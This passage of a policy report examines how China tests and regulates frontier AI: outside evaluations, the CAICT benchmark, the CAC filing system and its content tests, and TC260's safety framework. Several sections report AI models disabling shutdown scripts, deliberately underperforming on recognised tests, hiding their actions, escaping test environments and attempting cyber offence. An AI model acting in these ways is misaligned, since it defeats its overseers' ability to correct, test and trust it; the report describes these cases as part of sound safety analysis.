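CAISI had tested Chinese models before Kimi K3. In November 2025 it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. CAISI found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyber capability GLM-5.2 was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so it was fewer months behind in hacking than in general ability.

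These evaluations are partly about competition. Three of the four subjects in the Kimi K2 Thinking test have no direct connection with safety, and both assessments lead with the model's ranking against its rivals. They are still valuable evidence of dangerous capabilities, because the agencies do not depend on what a developer chooses to reveal. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a foreign government can test the model without the developer's permission.

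### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks models over time from 15 leading developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform is the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI uses benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis to give models a risk index in each of four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In the early results, the indices rose sharply over a year in all four areas.

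In its report on the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety with respect to loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July. In its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

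Models improved quickly in those months, and a more capable model is more dangerous if its safeguards stay the same. The increase in the second result also coincided with a new version of the platform, so part of it may reflect changes in the tests. The result is therefore not evidence that developers had become several times more careless.

The split between misuse and loss of control is more informative, and the DeepSeek results are consistent with it. Guardrails helped V4 Pro most on biological misuse, where they can detect and refuse a harmful request. A model that disables its shutdown software during a task may be working on a harmless request, so a filter on requests would not stop it. Chinese companies also have years of practice at filtering users' requests and models' answers because their regulators demand it, but they have had no comparable reason to practise keeping agents under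 control.

Chinese researchers also publish technical evaluations of frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), updated in February, proposes ways to reduce malicious exploitation and the risk of losing control of AI systems. It calls AI safety a global public good. Such work gives developers more methods to use, but access to a good method is weak evidence that a company applies it before a release.

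### The CAICT benchmark

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, is the closest thing China has to an official tester of frontier risks. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 to test the content that models produce, their resistance to attack and the safety of applications. It released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, calls this the most comprehensive overhaul so far. CAICT added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy, finance and transport. It also added a frontier safety category, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

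The published results have covered much less than the plan. The 2025 results covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The first results for 2026 covered agents that run on devices such as phones. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI thought it unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

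CAICT is willing to rate Chinese models poorly. In *ChinAI #351*, Ding (2026) describes a July 2025 assessment of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", its best category. Its researchers also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attempts to induce such output. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of content security risk.

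But most of the reported results are anonymous. Readers can learn that two models from these three developers were high risk without learning which ones, so the finding puts little public pressure on the company responsible. CAICT and the companies presumably know the names. Anonymity may make firms more willing to take part, and Ding notes that CAICT's work with the industry alliance is one reason its evaluation is updated regularly. For the 2026 round, CAICT planned to run tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results.

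Official testing also responds to events. After OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly through China in early 2026, the alliance began running security tests on the cloud platforms that host it. Researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a fix. Chinese institutions can evidently organise tests within months when a product worries them. But this was an ordinary cybersecurity problem with a visible product, and nobody has had to act as quickly to test a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

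### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades developers on 37 indicators in six areas. For its Summer 2026 grades, it gathered public documents and surveyed nine companies, three of them Chinese. Seven reviewers gave grades in each area, which the institute averaged. The reviewers included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
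|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| Previous edition, December 2025 | D (1.12) | D- (0.98) | D (1.02) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |

The most relevant row is risk assessment, whose indicators include tests of dangerous capabilities, how hard a company tries to draw out a model's full ability, trials of whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks, and testing by outsiders before release. All three Chinese companies failed it, while the three leading American developers got a C+.

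None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. Reviewers wrote that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership, and that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". This criticism is debatable in peacetime, since most governments want companies to follow the law. It would be stronger in a war, because if the government lowered its safety standards, a developer without its own would have no others to follow.

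The institute called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and said it had useful arrangements for responding to incidents. It also found that Alibaba did better than expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Outside China, xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, and Mistral came last.

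All three Chinese scores have fallen since the Future of Life Institute's previous edition in December 2025, and DeepSeek's fell by more than half. Part of the drop may come from a change in method, because the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use. The index's evidence ends on 3 June, before Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, Moonshot filtered its training data or DeepSeek's commissioned evaluation appeared. The index does not grade Moonshot at all. As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, so its standards may be strict.

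### Whether little disclosure means little testing

The index measures what companies reveal, and a company can test thoroughly while revealing almost nothing. It may want to protect commercial secrets or avoid helping attackers, or it may have no obligation to publish. Some testing in China clearly happens out of public view. CAICT has rated some models high risk but mostly does not tell the public which ones. The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with two layers of safety work, in the Qwen team and the group's security team, even though Alibaba did not answer the survey. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, a company the index does not cover.

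There is also evidence that testing is limited, at least for catastrophic risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority. If so, they will mainly test what regulators ask about, and Asia Society found that regulators still focus mostly on information security and content. Ding cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who directs an institute of AI governance, which describes Chinese frontier regulation as relying mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reporting to the government, without requiring regular red-teaming.

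A shortage of computing power may be another cause. Several people told the Asia Society that American restrictions undermine safety by leaving labs less computing power for testing and evaluation. Chinese companies want those restrictions lifted, so they have a motive to say this. But the shortage seems real, since nearly every AI researcher who spoke to Lawfare in China complained of it. A company short of chips has an obvious incentive to use them first for training and paying customers.

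Tests by outsiders partly solve this problem because they examine the model that people can use. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber operations despite its safeguards, and the safeguards on DeepSeek's V4 Pro failed under sustained attack, whatever testing the two companies had done in private. But an outside test cannot show whether a developer missed a weakness or found it and released the model anyway. Better testing would address the first case, but the second would require a rule against releasing such a model.

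The objection therefore counts against the claim that Chinese developers hardly test their models. It does little to reassure about catastrophic risk, because private tests protect nobody if they never delay a release, and GLM-5.3 is the only model here whose developer publicly delayed the weights for safety reasons. Private testing also makes a wartime change harder to detect. If a developer stopped publishing results during a war, outsiders might not be able to tell for months whether it was still testing as before or had cut its tests. Foreign evaluators could test the models themselves only as long as Chinese companies kept releasing weights or serving foreign users.

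## The filing system for public generative AI services

Foreign evaluators and developers choose which tests to run on Chinese models, but Chinese law requires some testing before a public launch. This requirement is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public normally has to assess it and then file it with the CAC. The assessment mainly covers what the model writes, and very little of it concerns catastrophic risk.

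### Who must file

The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out that this excludes research and internal applications. Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to file, which roughly means those that could influence what many people think or help them organise. The Measures do not define the phrase further, so the CAC has considerable discretion over which services must file.

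The April 2023 draft would have made every provider of public generative AI services apply for a security assessment (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text narrowed that duty to services with public opinion or mobilization features.

Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and algorithm filing. Algorithm filing is an older duty, which Han Kun traces to rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022. The CAC now runs a separate filing procedure for generative AI services and cites the Measures as its basis.

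### From self-assessment to central record

The company first assesses its own service or hires an outside agency to do so. The fullest public description of this step is in TC260's 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The assessor marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, three people sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal part.

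An application can continue even if the service fails a provision. The company can explain the failure, show that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply later. The report then concludes that the service partially meets the requirements. It is unclear how often the CAC accepts such reports.

The company then applies through its local CAC office. The Measures set no deadline for a decision and list no grounds for refusal, so much depends on how each office works. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's office had started to guide applicants individually and the average filing time had fallen from four months to two. By late February 2026, companies in Beijing had filed 216 models, more than anywhere else in China.

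The national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the filing and announces the new totals. In its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), it also tells providers to display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

Applications that directly call a model already on file, for example through an API, follow a lighter procedure. The local office registers them, and they do not need their own national filing, so their developers do not have to repeat tests on a model that someone else has assessed. However, an application can give the model new tools or tasks that the earlier assessment may not have covered.

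### The tests in the national standard

TC260-003 was the forerunner of a full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The official text is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so several companies that file services also helped write the tests. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but officials use it to support filing, so an applicant would take a risk by ignoring it.

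Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company cannot use the source. It repeats this check after collection, then filters all the data and tests what remains.

The company also has to build three sets of test material:

- A keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which covers political and discriminatory content and which the company updates at least once a week.
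- A bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out any of the 31 risks on the standard's list, updated at least once a month.
- Two banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer.

The last bank prevents a model from passing by refusing everything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model therefore has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

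| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
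| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

These figures are almost the same as in TC260-003, the 2024 document, which had all the pass marks in its main text. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark for answers as a requirement in the main text but puts the sample sizes and the table's other pass marks in an appendix "for reference". Editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, question how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

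#### An imaginary model that narrowly fails

Suppose a company has trained a text model on 50 million documents. Its staff read 4,000 of them and find 148 unacceptable, which leaves 96.3% acceptable, just above the required rate. Software then checks 5 million documents, the required 10%, and flags 80,000, for a pass rate of 98.4%. The training data passes both checks.

Next, the company draws 1,000 questions from its main bank. Staff accept 912 of the model's answers. In a second draw of 1,000, software accepts 905 answers. Both results are above 90%. The model also refuses 287 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the required 285.

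But it also refuses 17 of the 300 questions it should answer, perhaps including some about harmless points of Chinese history. The limit is 15, so the model fails with a refusal rate of 5.7%. Under the appendix, missing one threshold makes the whole item on output safety non-compliant, even though the model passed everything else.

The company could train the model to refuse less, but the model might then fail the other refusal test, where it has only two questions to spare. The company could also draw another 300 questions, since it wrote the questions itself and the standard does not forbid a second draw. Chance matters a lot with samples this small. A model that would refuse 4% of all such questions, comfortably within the limit, would still fail about 15% of the time. A narrow failure in a self-assessment is therefore a fairly weak obstacle, unless officials rerun the tests with their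 own questions.

### What the 31 risks cover

The standard sorts its risks into five groups. The last column gives the number of risks in each group multiplied by the minimum number of questions the company must write for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Fewest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
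| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, personal information, reputation, physical or mental health | 140 |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 40 |

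Political content and discrimination account for 17 of the 31 risks and 850 of the 1,130 questions these minimums require. The keyword library and the bank of questions to refuse need to cover only those 17. The political category also includes risks that are not narrowly political, such as promoting violence and terrorism, which most countries' regulators would also want a chatbot to avoid.

None of the 31 risks is about biological weapons, cyber offence or loss of control. Some of the broader categories might cover instructions for spreading a pathogen, as endangering somebody's health or promoting terrorism, and the first group has a catch-all for other content that the law prohibits. But nothing requires a company to write a question about pathogens.

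The standard pools all the risks into one pass mark, with no separate mark for the most dangerous questions. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 20 about danger to people's health, the minimum, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave harmful answers to all ten would lose one percentage point for them, so a model that scored 91.2% could have failed every one.

The tests also check only whether an answer contains forbidden material, whereas the voluntary frontier tests try to measure what a model can do.

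The standard has some provisions on security in the narrower sense. Companies must audit their code, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), watch for malicious inputs and separate the training system from the one that serves users. These provisions mostly protect the model and its users from attackers, and would do little to protect other people from someone who uses the model normally but for a harmful purpose.

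TC260 did mention catastrophic risks in one sentence of the 2024 document, where it told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that people could use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The sentence had no accompanying test or pass mark, and the 2025 standard has no such clause. The omission may be only a matter of drafting, because a warning that nobody can check is of little use in a standard meant for inspections, and TC260 treats such risks in a separate framework. Still, the standard that companies now test against contains less about catastrophic risk than the 2024 document did, although models have become far more capable since then.

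### How fast the lists have grown

The number of filed services has roughly quadrupled in under two years. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, which implies 302 at the end of 2024. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) gives 439 for the middle of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 988 for the middle of 2026. The most recent count is in the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026.

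| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registrations are growing faster. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications, while the national CAC completed 133 filings. As more companies build on models already on file, a larger share of the services the public uses goes through registration, the lighter procedure.

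These totals are a poor guide to frontier models, because China has perhaps a dozen companies near the frontier and most of the 1,245 services come from elsewhere. The September and October batch included three services that run on phones and one that imitates human companionship. The totals do show a heavy workload, since 133 filings in two months is more than two a day. At that rate, officials seem unlikely to examine many of the models for dangerous capabilities.

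The Cyberspace Administration of China also recorded only one change to an existing filing in those two months, though developers update their models far more often than that. Under the 2025 standard, developers should reassess a model in-house after an important update. Most updates seem to get no review beyond that, although a company could also file a new version as a new service.

A filing has commercial value too. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* offers organisations in the zone a subsidy of up to half the cost of using a model, capped at 5 million yuan, but only for models on file with the CAC. The subsidy also covers models that a customer runs privately. A developer who sells only to businesses may therefore choose to file even where the Measures do not clearly require it.

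### Research models, internal use and military systems

Under Article 2 of the Measures, the filing system does not cover companies, research and educational institutions, industry associations and similar bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption applies regardless of a model's capability, so even the most powerful model in the country does not need a filing while it is kept inside the laboratory. A small shopping chatbot may need one if it is offered to the public.

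The filing rules therefore do not apply while a frontier developer trains and internally tests a model, or when its own engineers use an unreleased model to write code or run experiments. Some of the risks that most worry safety researchers can arise at this stage, such as the theft of an unreleased model or a loss of control during internal use. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments partly filled this gap by issuing trial measures on the ethics review of AI research. According to Merits & Tree, another Chinese law firm, reviewers are to consider whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, whether its design is reasonable and whether the research has scientific or social value. The review covers research models, but it is not a test with pass marks.

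The Measures also don't cover a service offered only to users abroad. It is less clear whether they cover open weights. They define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide a service, including through an API, and do not mention publishing weights. A company that runs a public chatbot in China has to file the chatbot, but putting the same model's weights on a website may not count as providing a service. The content tests still have some effect on open models. The 90% mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any outside filter, so a company has to train acceptable answers into the model, and that training stays in the weights until somebody alters them.

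The filing system excludes military systems for the same reason as internal ones. A model that a PLA unit runs on its own network does not serve the public, so nobody has to file it or test it against the 31 risks. The Interim Measures, TC260-003 and the 2025 standard do not name the armed forces as either exempt or regulated. A military exemption was unnecessary because the limit to public services already has that effect.

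This matters for wartime mobilization because the same developer can file one model for public use and supply a modified version to the military without filing it. The military version might have to behave differently, because an analyst who asks about separatist movements or Chinese losses needs an answer, and the tests for public services push a model towards refusing some such questions. The armed forces may set their own tests, but those would not come from the CAC.

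### Filing in an emergency

The Measures have no emergency clause or waiver provision. Article 17 requires providers of the relevant services to carry out the assessment and the filing. On this text alone, the CAC could not excuse a public service from filing because a war had begun. The seven agencies behind the Measures could presumably amend them, and another law, such as the mobilization law discussed later, could override them. Merits & Tree noted in July 2026 that the state planning commission wanted to speed up work on a general AI law, which could change the whole arrangement.

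The CAC has much more freedom over speed. It has no deadline or minimum review period, so it could approve an urgent service in days without breaking the Measures. Beijing's office has already halved its average time in peacetime. Officials there credited closer guidance for applicants, and nothing indicates whether they also checked less. A wartime office could save time either way, and outsiders who saw only the approval date could not tell which.

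Tightening would be the easiest of the three. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Officials can order corrections, suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious, and arrange to block foreign services that break the rules. They can also use the tests, under which companies are supposed to update their keyword libraries every week "in accordance with actual cybersecurity requirements". New forbidden terms about a blockade or a defeat could therefore reach every major chatbot within days, without any change in the law.

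There is good evidence that the CAC can act on this scale. According to Merits & Tree, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI. It dealt with nearly nine times as many products as there were services and applications on its lists at the end of June, so many of the offending products had probably never gone through the filing system.

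Any account of what the CAC would do in a war over Taiwan is speculative. It would probably keep the filing requirement for public chatbots and make the political tests stricter, because a government at war has more reason than usual to worry about what people read. It might also approve some services faster, such as those for hospitals or logistics. It would have little reason to waive filing for military models, which do not need to file now. If it kept filing and tightened the political tests, public models would face more checks on what they write about the war, but still none designed to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon.

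## Official views of catastrophic risk: the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260, the committee responsible for the tests for public chatbots, addresses catastrophic risk in a separate, voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It published the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work. The drafters included one of the CAC's technical centres, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies. The framework is therefore a good guide to how the regulator and its advisers think about AI risk but, because it is voluntary, a weaker guide to what they would enforce.

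### Three classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by their origin.

| Class | Where the risk comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Faults in models, algorithms, data, computing hardware and software | Models that deceive evaluators, poisoned training data, theft of model weights |
| Application | Misuse of AI, or failures when people put it to work | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
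| Derivative | AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | In the extreme case, AI that escapes human control |

Because *anquan* means both safety and security, the class of inherent risks includes export controls as well as hallucinations and biased training data. The entry on export controls describes "individual countries" using them to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, a reference to American trade policy.

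### Loss of control, self-improvement and cyberattack

TC260 treats some forms of loss of control as a fault that models already have. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts so that they could keep working. Other models in these reports recognised a test and deliberately did worse, concealed what they had done, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score.

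The note names no developer. Its last case resembles a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. The model repository Hugging Face investigated that intrusion with help from Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But Chinese models have behaved similarly, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did in Concordia AI's shutdown test. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment in August.

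In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether the pace and direction of this process will go beyond what people can foresee and control. It calls for attention and vigilance but does not propose limiting research on self-improving systems.

The framework is more detailed on cyberattack. It says a person with little skill could order an attack in plain language, and people could build autonomous cyberweapons and spread them. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples might all fail. Uneven progress in AI could also upset the balance of cyber power, presumably between countries as well as companies. The last danger it lists is that an agent with a legitimate task might decide to break into a system to complete it, and in a serious case cause a large incident without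 warning.

### Weapons of mass destruction

On 15 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry how it assessed the risk that someone could use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the framework released the day before and said China took AI's inherent and derivative risks very seriously. Yicai's account of his answer includes no assessment of the biological risk.

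Other official documents cover catastrophic AI risks unevenly. A November 2025 government white paper on arms control calls the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI thought this was the first central government policy document to highlight that danger, but found no mention of AI in the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats. It suggested that the white paper highlighted the chemical risks because China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety and wanted to draw attention to it.

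An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises, went further in a report the same month. The report covers misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and missile fields, and proposes that countries agree in advance on emergency procedures, such as suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of a model. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with a Cambridge researcher. However, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, so the report is better evidence of what the experts think than of what their political superiors think.

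### What changed from 2024 to 2026

| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent and application | Adds derivative risks | Lists agents and robots separately |
| Grading of risks | None | Introduces grading principles | Grades by scenario, intelligence and scale |
| Loss of control | A possibility that nobody can rule out | Could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Includes behaviour already reported in tests |

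Version 1.0 warned that AI might one day "independently acquire external resources, reproduce itself, generate self-awareness, and seek external power" (translation from China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks*, 2024). This was a remarkable warning for an official Chinese document, but it described a distant future. The Straits Times notes that version 2.0 added the possibility of an unexpectedly large jump in intelligence before this happens. Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

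SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, considers the finer risk classes and the grading principles the main changes in version 2.0. Version 3.0 keeps that structure but shifts the emphasis to agents, with a nine-page appendix on managing their risks. The drafters made this shift because models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so a mistake or a malicious instruction could do damage outside the chat window.

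The drafters have also become more specific about current models. The 2026 note describes things that models have done, so a sceptical official would find it harder to dismiss as science fiction than the 2024 passage on loss of control.

### Grading and the guidance to developers

TC260 grades a risk by the setting in which people use the AI, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Higher-graded risks should get stronger measures. For example, an agent that controls part of a power grid should rank above a shopping assistant built on the same model, and a service with 100 million users above one with a thousand.

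This works reasonably well for finished products but less well for frontier models. A model that a developer is still testing in the laboratory has no users and no setting, so it could receive a high grade only for its intelligence. Open-weight models are hard to grade because the setting and scale of their use are unknown at release.

The framework has separate guidance for model developers, application deployers, operators and users. The guidance for model developers takes up only about two of the Chinese text's nearly 50 pages. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), TC260 expects companies in general to build safety requirements into every stage of a product's life, from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of assessment, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry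 out spot checks.

That would be a real advance if it happened. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told the same programme that China still urgently needed regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails.

Version 3.0 prohibits certain conduct by people downloading and using open models, according to the presenter of a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Such rules are hard to apply to someone running published weights on a private machine, especially abroad.

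### Legal force

The framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in the television interview that regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise a company. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) also quotes Wen as saying that companies that follow it will win users' trust more easily. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules.

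Some of those rules have since appeared. A week after version 2.0, TC260 published a guide to classifying and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found that the guide did not explicitly address frontier risks but created communication channels that could be useful in a catastrophe. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents. The Straits Times reports that these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

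None of this gives officials a clear power to stop a dangerous model before release. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to Concordia AI, Zhou would add this power after China passes a general AI law, and concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether China needs one now. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on AI legislation, but a bill is still some way off.

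### Innovation as "the first task"

TC260 makes promoting AI innovation and development "the first task" in the framework's opening principles. In the same sentence, it makes preventing and defusing risks the starting point and end point, gives development and security equal weight, and calls for research on agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic risks. It can pursue all of these aims unless circumstances force it to choose between them.

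If development and safety conflicted, the wording would favour development, because innovation is the only aim that the drafters put first. But another principle calls for timely measures against risks to the public's rights, national security or human survival. The most natural reading is that development comes first by default and safety takes priority when the danger is serious enough. The principles do not specify how serious the danger must be or which measures would follow. They also list national security and human survival together, without indicating which would prevail if building a more dangerous model seemed to protect the country.

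Chinese officials and scholars tend to deny that safety and innovation conflict. Wen argues that unsafe innovation is destructive and so hardly counts as innovation, and that regulators can tighten or loosen their demands as risks change. CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety governance makes a similar case, describing a "safety core" inside a "development flywheel". Sandboxes, in which companies can test new technology under supervision, are supposed to leave room for mistakes. This approach is sensible for a customer service agent, but less helpful for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the first mistake could be catastrophic.

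### CAICT's ranking

In a November 2025 report, CAICT was more explicit about priorities. It ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It gave high priority to risks that are severe, likely and present in current systems. Leaks from chatbots in certain industries got medium priority because they are common but do less damage.

CAICT rated loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence "medium-low". It judged the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia AI was surprised that the report didn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had stressed them publicly. The report gave much more attention to cyber misuse, supported by CAICT's own tests of coding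 models.

The ranking is a defensible way to use scarce regulatory effort, but it is known to work poorly for disasters that happen only once. If officials wait until loss of control is likely and the technology is mature, they may have little time left to prepare. The ranking would also matter in a war, when immediate threats such as foreign hacking would probably seem even more urgent.

The ranking may also be out of date. TC260's September 2026 note describes models resisting shutdown and breaking out of tests, and by CAICT's own method such cases should raise both likelihood and maturity. The frontier category CAICT has since added to its safety benchmark suggests its thinking was moving in that direction. But the benchmark's history is a reason for caution. Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the original version already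 included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but that CAICT's later updates were much narrower.

### What the leaders have said

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping told officials to pay close attention to AI's inherent and derivative risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Version 3.0 has almost the same phrase in its principle on loss of control. TC260 probably took the phrase from Xi, but Xi may also have drawn on the framework, because version 2.0 already distinguished between inherent and derivative risks.

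Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described a different danger. In an article on 13 September, he warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security across the board. Both Xi and Chen were talking about catastrophic risks, but Xi's warning suggests restraint in building systems that people may not be able to control, while Chen's could just as easily support building a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

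According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is a powerful but governable technology. Xi's remark fits this view, since he demanded control of AI and did not predict that people would lose it.

### The US–China talks

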